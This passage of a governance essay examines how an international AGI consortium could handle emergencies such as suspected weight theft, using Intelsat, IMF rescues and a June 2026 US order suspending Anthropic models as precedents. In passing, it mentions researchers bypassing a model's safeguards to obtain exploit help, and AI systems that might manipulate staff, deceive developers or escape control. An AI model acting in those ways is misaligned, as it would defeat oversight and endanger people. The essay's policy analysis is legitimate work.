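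Under MacAskill's plan, US allies would have about the same relative protection as Intelsat's other members had. To pass an important decision at Intelsat, the United States needed 12.5 of the 39.9 percentage points of the vote that other members held, or 31 per cent. Under MacAskill's plan, if all equity carried votes, it would need 14.7 of 48 points, which is also 31 per cent.

MacAskill did not copy Intelsat's rule for breaking deadlocks. On budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra 12.5 points needed for a decision fell to 8.5 if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5. European members could therefore delay a decision for two months but not block it indefinitely, and the United States still needed support from other members. Two months would be far too long to wait if a model were stolen, but a similar rule with a deadline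 of hours or days could suit an emergency because it would prevent deadlock without letting the largest member act alone.

Members made most decisions unanimously. That may mean the United States consulted its partners properly, or that those partners saw no point in voting against a majority.

The American majority did not last. The interim agreements obliged the United States to call negotiations on permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. The permanent agreements capped its votes at 40 per cent, however much it used the system, and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979. The most encouraging part of the precedent is that a dominant state kept its promise to give up control.

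The United States agreed to share control of a satellite system for reasons that may not apply to AGI. Everyone expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it accepted less influence later in exchange for a quick start and control over the early choices. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory. And it gave up relatively little that mattered for its security, because armed forces ran separate satellite systems.

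The draft AGI treaty is also an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI increases the American lead, the United States will have less reason to accept a smaller share when the treaty is due to be replaced, as Forethought acknowledges. The allies might also wait up to five years for a larger share of the votes while the project makes its most important decisions. Intelsat offers little evidence about emergencies, since its members used its rules mainly to choose satellites and contractors.

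### Plans without a consortium

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an open global investment model, in which one or more companies would develop AGI and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. Foreign shareholders could vote, but the government of the country where a company was based could still block a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. That government would promise not to seize the company. The model has no special procedure for emergencies, so in practice the host government would decide what to do. Foreign shareholders could vote on how the company responded to a government order, but not on the order itself. As a last resort, other governments could seize data centres on their own soil. Bostrom also imagines a device that would disable the hardware if enough parties agreed.

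The most detailed emergency rules are in a plan for a project that the United States would run alone. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run at once by telling one designated person, whom the project keeps away from the model so that it cannot manipulate them. The plan then requires more senior approval the longer the pause lasts:

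| Time after the halt | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The designated person stops the run |
| Within about an hour | The staff who asked for the halt justify it to the compliance and risk teams |
| Several hours later | If the threat seems credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official of the executive branch |
| After that | The board decides whether to resume |

The President could also order a halt, for instance in a diplomatic crisis, but would have to go through the same designated person, because the data centres would have no outside connection. Before each new stage, such as using a model internally or giving it access to more systems, staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that the stage was safe. The board would consist of technical experts with powers granted by Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to prepare plans for stolen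 weights, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power.

These rules make a run easy to stop and hard to restart. The obvious danger is that someone could sabotage a run by pretending to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of this risk because nobody can rule out that an AI would escape human control within hours or even minutes, so the most cautious policy is to let any staff member stop a run immediately. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour should reduce the danger of sabotage. A consortium could give its own staff much the same right to stop a run. The President's role is harder to transfer, because nine governments would have to agree on who held it, and a board of American experts appointed under American law would not reassure the other eight.

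Some plans try to avoid dependence on one dominant member. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with useful but limited AI capacity, and cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies catch up. The plan's final check is "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat between states that is modelled on nuclear deterrence and needs no vote.

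### June 2026: the United States withdraws two models

The United States has already used emergency powers over advanced AI. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that three days later the government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It also says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

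The order was an export control, a restriction on supplying technology to foreigners. It allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order for a voluntary system of government access to new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
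| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same, and that the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge it. But a government that suspects a serious flaw in a widely used model has good reason to act before it is sure.

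The controls ended after Anthropic made promises to the US government, but not to its users abroad. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary kept the right to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to reduce its dependence on American AI.

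The legal basis is open to dispute. The order of 2 June expressly ruled out a mandatory licensing system, and Just Security argues that the President could not have created one without statutory authority. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the administration has in effect created one anyway. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it more widely. Conner accepts that restricting the Anthropic models may have been legitimate and thinks a president may need a temporary power of this kind. But he wants Congress to add disclosure, court review and a right to overrule the president.

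No multilateral body was responsible for the models, so the June action did not bypass or override one. But the United States could use the same kind of order against a consortium. Suppose MacAskill's project had hired Anthropic, and the nine founders had properly voted to deploy the model. An identical order would have cut off officials and engineers from the eight founders other than the United States, even though those countries partly owned the system. Their votes would not have helped, because the order would have come from the Commerce Department, not the project's board. They could have used their kill switches to shut the model down for the Americans too, but not to restore their own access.

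Intelsat had a milder version of this problem when American arms-export rules made it hard to obtain technical information from military satellite systems. A treaty could oblige the United States to exempt the project from its export controls, or to consult the other founders before applying those controls, but MacAskill's draft has no such clause. The United States might also treat a project it had founded with close allies more gently than a private company, and one order that lasted 18 days is too little evidence to tell.

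The Trump administration completed its framework for new AI models in August but did not publish it, so other governments cannot easily find out how it affects them. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner 2026), it was still unknown in October whether the framework prevents American companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. A consortium of the kind MacAskill describes would require them to do so.

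## What the financial cases imply for emergencies in an AGI consortium

Researchers who design international institutions for AI seldom use crisis lending as a precedent. The usual precedents, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), are civil aviation, the UN's climate panel, CERN, health partnerships, arms control and the bodies that set financial standards. The financial bodies write rules for banks but do not lend in a crisis, so even this precedent does not cover emergencies. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI from security agreements, but leaves for future work which decisions an international AI institution should make and how it should make them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) identifies designing an emergency response plan as a research priority.

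*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) is mainly about who should pay for the harm from AI incidents. It compares these incidents with financial crashes and cites the IMF as an example of states managing urgent risks together, but argues that a slow government response may do less damage after an AI incident than in a crash or a pandemic. That is probably right for most AI accidents, though the theft of a powerful model is a harder case. Nobody appears to have tested the five claims below against both the financial record and the plans for a consortium, so applying them to AI is an inference that deserves less confidence than the history behind it.

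### Whoever holds the scarce resource decides

In the six crises that Stone studied, decisions moved from the IMF's Board to the governments that could supply money. GAO's *Financial Crisis Management* (1997) describes a similar pattern inside the American government during four crises of the 1980s, including Mexico's in 1982 and the stock market crash of 1987. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve led the response because they had the money, access and expertise, although a single agency rarely had everything it needed.

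In the consortium that William MacAskill designed for Forethought, half the computing power would be in the United States, and the companies he suggests as developers are all American-owned. If an emergency required using a model, for example to defend against a cyberattack, the United States would therefore be in much the same position as it was with dollars in the financial crises.

The financial pattern should apply more to using and releasing models than to halting them. A financial rescue requires somebody to provide dollars, but anyone who controls a data centre can turn off its computers. The Dutch government could shut down a data centre in the Netherlands even if Washington objected, though it could not shut down one in Virginia.

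In the first hours of an emergency, a consortium may be shorter of information than of computing power. In December 1994 the US Treasury knew more about Mexico's troubles than the IMF did. Stone found that IMF staff reports gave no useful early warning in any of the six crises, partly because officials did not trust the Board to keep information confidential. A consortium's board would have the same problem, and the secrets would be more valuable. Engineers at an American company would probably learn of a danger first and American officials second.

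### Slow procedure invites a bypass

After the Mexican rescue, the IMF adopted an emergency procedure, which its Independent Evaluation Office says the G7 recommended. The procedure gives an idea of how fast a large multilateral body can move. Under the timetable in the IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (1995), staff aim to send directors the documents within about five days of agreeing a programme with the borrower, and the Board can vote 48 to 72 hours later.

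Before all this, the IMF has to negotiate with the borrower. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then its managing director, told the IMF Survey that "very quickly means two weeks at most". A country can survive two weeks with a bridge loan, but some AI emergencies would be over by then.

The rescues only partly support the claim that dominant states bypass multilateral institutions because those institutions are slow. Slowness explains the American loans to Mexico in 1982, but not the four swap lines for emerging markets in 2008, because the IMF had its own facility ready the same day. In 1995 the IMF's vote was hurried, but the Mexican and American governments had used up most of the time before it.

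A faster procedure would remove urgency as an excuse for acting alone, though it would not stop a state that was determined to do so. If a consortium could decide within an hour and the United States acted without asking it for a decision, the other members would know that urgency was not the reason.

### Domestic checks may bind more than allies do

The IMF approved its 1995 loan to Mexico despite European abstentions, but President Clinton's own plan to guarantee loans to Mexico failed in Congress without a vote. The Treasury decided not to lend to Thailand in 1997 partly because it feared Congress's reaction. In these cases, Congress constrained the administration more than foreign governments did.

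But they often changed how a rescue happened rather than whether it did. Mexico still got its rescue because the president went around Congress, and a president could do the same over AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models without needing a vote. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it used an "is-informed" letter, which told Anthropic alone that it needed a licence before supplying the models to any foreign person. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes such broad executive discretion as the Trump administration's preferred way of governing.

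The Federal Reserve's independence makes it a stronger check. Congress could create a comparable body for AI, such as the board of technical experts with statutory powers that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for an American project.

Even a well-designed American check would have a serious drawback for the other members, because the people running it would answer to Americans. The legislators who opposed the Mexican guarantees wanted the United States to do less for foreigners. Their successors might stop a president from sharing the consortium's model as well as from seizing it.

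### Exceptions persist, though not always

The financial cases are mixed on whether emergency arrangements last. The Federal Reserve had swap lines with the same fourteen central banks in 2008 and 2020, and five of those lines are now permanent. But the temporary lines closed both times, and the IMF abolished the exception it had made for Greece less than six years after creating it.

Research on other international bodies helps to explain which exceptions last. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, studies what he calls authority leaps. An organisation declares that a crisis leaves it no choice, takes powers that its rules do not clearly give it, and intrudes on the rights of the states or people affected. He shows how several of these powers became permanent, and covers two that did not in E-International Relations' *International Organizations’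 Emergency Powers*:

| Body and emergency | What it did | What happened to the power |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Ordered every state to change its laws against terrorist financing, within three weeks and without public debate | Lasted. The Council issued similar orders in 2004, 2014 and 2017 |
| UN Security Council, same emergency | Punished people on a list of terror suspects, who had no legal remedy | Cut back after years of protest and court rulings |
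| World Health Organization (WHO), SARS outbreak of 2003 | Warned travellers away from parts of China and Canada without those governments' consent | Lasted. Members wrote emergency powers into the rules in 2005 |
| WHO, swine flu pandemic of 2009 | Declared a pandemic and took emergency measures | Cut back after a backlash |

Kreuder-Sonnen argues that emergency powers tend to last, though not always, for several reasons. An organisation can seldom take such powers unless its strongest members at least tolerate it, so those members tend to benefit and can then block repeal. Rules that require a large majority for changes normally protect minorities, but they also protect measures introduced during the emergency. Courts are also reluctant to overrule decisions that officials call vital.

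Power alone can't explain why the Security Council kept its new power to order changes to national laws but accepted limits on its new power to blacklist individuals, because the United States and most of the other permanent members wanted to keep both. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that opponents win when they can persuade others that a measure is disproportionate. This is easier when the crisis has faded, when the measure does not seem to work, or when it violates rights that almost everybody recognises. The blacklists denied individuals a hearing, and the dispute over them peaked between 2006 and 2012, when fear of terrorism had receded. The orders to change national laws intruded only on the rights of states, and the Council issued such orders again in 2004, when the fear was still strong.

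The theory rests on six cases, and knowing how each argument ended makes it easier to say that a crisis had lost its urgency. But suppose that the United States responds to a security scare by barring the other consortium members' engineers from the most advanced model. Worryingly, the theory predicts that the ban would tend to stay. The threat would last as long as rivals wanted the weights, nobody outside the project could tell whether the ban worked, and it would violate no individual right as widely accepted as the right to a hearing. If the consortium treated the ban as an ordinary decision, the United States could also keep it in place with its own 52 per cent of the votes.

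Emergency powers may also make emergencies more common. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's *WHO decides on the exception?* describes an "emergency trap", in which having such powers makes them easier to use. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* discusses a similar process in AI, in which treating access to frontier models as an existential threat justifies leaving decisions to fewer people.

Cutting the powers back also has risks. The WHO's members restricted it after swine flu, and it then responded badly to the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The restrictions may not have caused the poor response, but a body whose members have just punished it for overreacting has good reason to hesitate next time.

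### Those left out build substitutes

Larger reserves, the Asian swap network and China's rescue loans gave many governments some alternative to the IMF, although exclusion was only one cause of each and some of these alternatives were weak.

Members of MacAskill's consortium would have fewer alternatives. They would promise not to train models above a set size without the project's permission, so building a serious substitute would break the treaty. They would also need advanced chips, and countries not in good standing with the project would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill suggests that other democracies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", but the threat is more plausible before they join and if AGI is still many years away.

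Weak alternatives would remove much of the restraint in Stone's theory, which depends on members being able to leave. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a normal year was worth 10 to a small member, a takeover cost it 30 and leaving was worth 0, so it would accept a takeover in at most one year in four. If leaving means having no advanced AI while others have it, and is therefore worth −10, the condition for staying becomes

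10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* ≥ −10,

and the member will tolerate takeovers in up to half of all years. The dominant state could override the consortium twice as often before anyone left.

An excluded state could steal an AI model, whereas it had no way to steal the Federal Reserve's ability to create dollars. The Cipher Brief argues that American companies' unreleased models will be especially attractive to China because they are likely to be better at software engineering, scientific research and acting on their own. Excluding more countries may therefore give more of them a reason to steal models.

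### Where the comparison fails

A lender knows the most it can lose. In 1995 the United States promised Mexico $20 billion, which was the most it could have lost if Mexico had defaulted, and Mexico repaid early. Governments cannot recall a stolen or released model, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. The damage also has no obvious limit, since it depends on what people later do with the model. The financial cases therefore probably make unilateral action look safer than it would be with AGI, at least when the action is to release or use a model.

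Countries that the Federal Reserve refused to lend dollars to in 2008 could prepare for the next crisis by saving dollars, which work equally well whoever holds them. A country can't save up AGI in the same way. It could stockpile chips or keep copies of older models, but these may be of little use against a much more capable system.

Governments also get quick feedback in a financial crisis. The peso fell when investors thought a rescue was too small and rose when they believed in Mexico's new economic plan. After the American order of June 2026, other governments had no comparable way to judge whether the danger had been real or the response had helped. An AGI consortium might likewise act on a false alarm and never learn that it was false.

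Not all of the differences count against fast unilateral action. Defenders of the 1995 and 2008 rescues argue that waiting for wider agreement would have been worse. GAO observed that swift and sometimes improvised action seemed to limit the damage in the four crises it studied. But it chose only crises that officials had contained, so its study cannot show how often swift action fails. If a model could do irreversible harm within hours, letting somebody act at once would be easier to justify than it was in finance, though letting one government decide everything that follows would be harder to justify.

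### A suspected theft at two in the morning

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday in July, security staff at the consortium's data centre in Virginia see encrypted data leaving a computer that holds an unreleased model. It could be a theft or a badly configured backup. The weights take up 2 terabytes, and the connection carries 1 gigabit per second, so a complete copy would take

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) / (10⁹ bits per second) = 16,000 seconds,

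or just under four and a half hours. Somebody has to decide whether to cut the connection. Later, somebody will have to decide whom to lock out, whether to accuse another country, and when to restart.

**A vote of all members** would probably come too late. Even the IMF's emergency timetable gives directors at least 48 hours with the documents, about eleven times as long as the copy would take. Members could vote by telephone, but most delegates would want instructions from their governments first. An accomplice in any of the nine governments could also warn the thief. MacAskill's proposal to limit the board to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment might mean fewer calls, but it could exclude a founder as small as New Zealand.

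A vote is much better suited to accusing a country or cutting off its access. These decisions would bind every member, and a few days' delay would do little harm. Once a thief has the whole model, the weights "cannot be unreleased", as Hastings-Woodhouse puts it, and most of the remaining work is diplomacy.

The United States acting alone could cut the connection in Virginia within minutes, but it would need help if the data was leaving from a data centre in another country. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with AI agents, which can run across several companies' systems, so no single party controls every place where they must be stopped.

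American officials might also go further than the theft required and, as in June 2026, shut out all foreigners. The other eight founders would then be unable to check the evidence. In the worst case, the United States itself would be copying the model to leave the consortium, and a rule that left emergencies to Washington would put it in charge of the response.

A small group with temporary powers could act as quickly. Three people could always be on duty: an American, an official from another founding country, and the head of the project's security shift. Any two of them could cut connections and freeze access at every site for 72 hours. They could not restart, release or delete the model, accuse anyone, or expel a member.

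The reason for limiting them to stops is that a mistaken stop is cheap compared with a theft. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the damage from a theft and *C* the cost of stopping, they should stop when

*pL* > *C*.

If a stop costs $100 million and a theft would do $50 billion of damage, a stop is justified when the chance of a real theft is above 0.2 per cent. At one alarm a week, stopping every time would cost $5.2 billion a year, which would still be worthwhile if it prevented one theft every nine and a half years. These figures are guesses, but the threshold stays low unless a stop is very expensive, as it could be if hospitals or a cyber defence depended on the model. After fifty false alarms, the people on duty may also stop taking them seriously. Accusing a nuclear-armed state needs far better evidence than a stop does, because a false accusation could do as much damage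 as the theft.

| | Vote of all members | United States alone | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to cut the connection | Hours or days | Minutes in the United States, longer elsewhere | Minutes |
| If another state is the thief | Probably too late | Probably works | Probably works |
| If the United States is taking the model | It can outvote the rest | Fails | Works only if the other two can cut the connection themselves |
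| Main danger | Delay and leaks | A lasting exclusion of the other members | Too many stops |

Of the three options, the small group is best for the first few hours of an emergency, and a vote is best for measures meant to last. The United States could still bypass the consortium, because an American agency could issue its own order, but with the small group in place it would have less need to.

The project could also reduce its need for emergency powers by limiting the connection's speed. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than 18 days, which is long enough for even a slow board to meet. The limit would slow legitimate transfers between data centres too, so the project might have to move models physically under guard.

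### What members should settle beforehand

Lawyers who study national emergencies ask similar questions. For the International Law Association, Binder, Cerna and colleagues (2025) examine the threshold for declaring an emergency, who must be notified, how long it lasts and who controls it. A consortium would need rules on these points that work even when its most powerful member dislikes them.

**Triggers.** When the IMF adopted its emergency procedure in 1995, some directors worried that it had no objective test for a crisis, and others replied that nobody could define one in advance. The IMF's 2020 pandemic procedures required the managing director's judgement to draw on an assessment by the WHO. A consortium could set a numerical trigger for theft, such as an unexplained transfer of a certain size. Setting one for a model that seems to be deceiving its developers would be much harder,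 so the duty officers would need some discretion.

A trigger also has to stay the same throughout an emergency. The IMF's Board changed its rule on doubtful debts in the same decision that approved the Greek loan of 2010. A consortium could guard against this by requiring that changes to its emergency rules apply only to future emergencies.

The IMF's pandemic procedures are a good model for setting expiry dates on a consortium's emergency measures. *Streamlining Procedures for Board Consideration of the Fund's Emergency Financing* (2020) records that they lasted three months unless the Board renewed them, and that the Board could end them sooner. In July 2020 the Board renewed them until 5 October. But such limits can be removed. The committee that had to keep renewing the Federal Reserve's swap lines eventually voted to remove their expiry date.

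Under a simple-majority rule, a member with 52 per cent of the votes could renew emergency powers alone. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that national emergency powers should need a larger majority each time a legislature extends them. If all equity carried votes in MacAskill's consortium, a 60 per cent threshold would require the United States to win over five founders of average size, or other shareholders with as many votes.

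Restrictions on people and halts of a model need different defaults. Foreign engineers regain access when a ban on them expires, but letting a halt expire would restart a possibly compromised model because the board could not agree. A halt should therefore continue until somebody approves ending it, but *The Law of Stop* finds that no existing legal instrument specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. Under a simple majority, the United States could restart the model alone, while under a two-thirds rule a few members might keep it off indefinitely. Intelsat lowered the required majority after a fixed time, which would be a reasonable compromise here if the lower majority still required some support from members other than the United States.

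**Shared physical control.** Voting rights are of little use if one government controls every building. If each of the nine founders can stop the project alone, however, a mistake by any of them will stop it. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance in a given year of using its kill switch by mistake or under threat. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6%.

If two governments must act together and their mistakes are independent, the chance of acting by mistake falls to about 0.3 per cent. Their mistakes would often be correlated, because the same false report could mislead several governments at once. Still, requiring two governments seems a good balance, provided neither has to be the United States.

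The switches also need a plan that everyone has accepted beforehand. *The Law of Stop* proposes that, before a system goes into use, an interruption plan should bind every party whose cooperation a stop requires. It also proposes that emergency orders specify the activity to be stopped and limit the disruption to other users. Some financial officials GAO interviewed did not want to write down their plans, either because they feared starting a panic or because no crisis matches its plan exactly. The fear of panic applies less to a consortium, which has no depositors, but parts of the plan should be secret because a thief could use them.

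**Duties to notify.** In 1995 the US Treasury Secretary learned of the IMF's larger loan to Mexico before the directors who would vote on it did. The IMF's emergency procedure now requires management to tell the Board immediately and to avoid public statements that prejudge its decision.

A consortium would need a faster warning system. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, it cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. By 1979 it sent warnings to all recipients at once, and the State Department's drills now aim for delivery in under ten minutes. An equivalent for the nine founders would stop Washington from hearing first. To avoid helping an accomplice, the first message could announce the stop without revealing how the staff had detected the transfer.

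The duty must also start before anyone is harmed. LawAI notes that three of the four kinds of incident in the American reporting rules it examines require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer. A theft that has not yet hurt anybody fits none of them, although a warning would be most useful at that point.

Stone's case for releasing records also applies to reviews of emergency measures, but timing matters as much as openness. The IMF's emergency procedure calls for a full review of the borrower's response within one to two months of a loan, while there is still time to change the programme. A consortium should likewise require a first report before members vote on renewing any emergency measure. It should also keep copies of the data centre's logs in several countries so that no government can edit them alone. A later investigation could be more thorough but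 might come too late to affect the decision. The IMF's critical review of its Greek programme came a year after Greece had restructured its debt.
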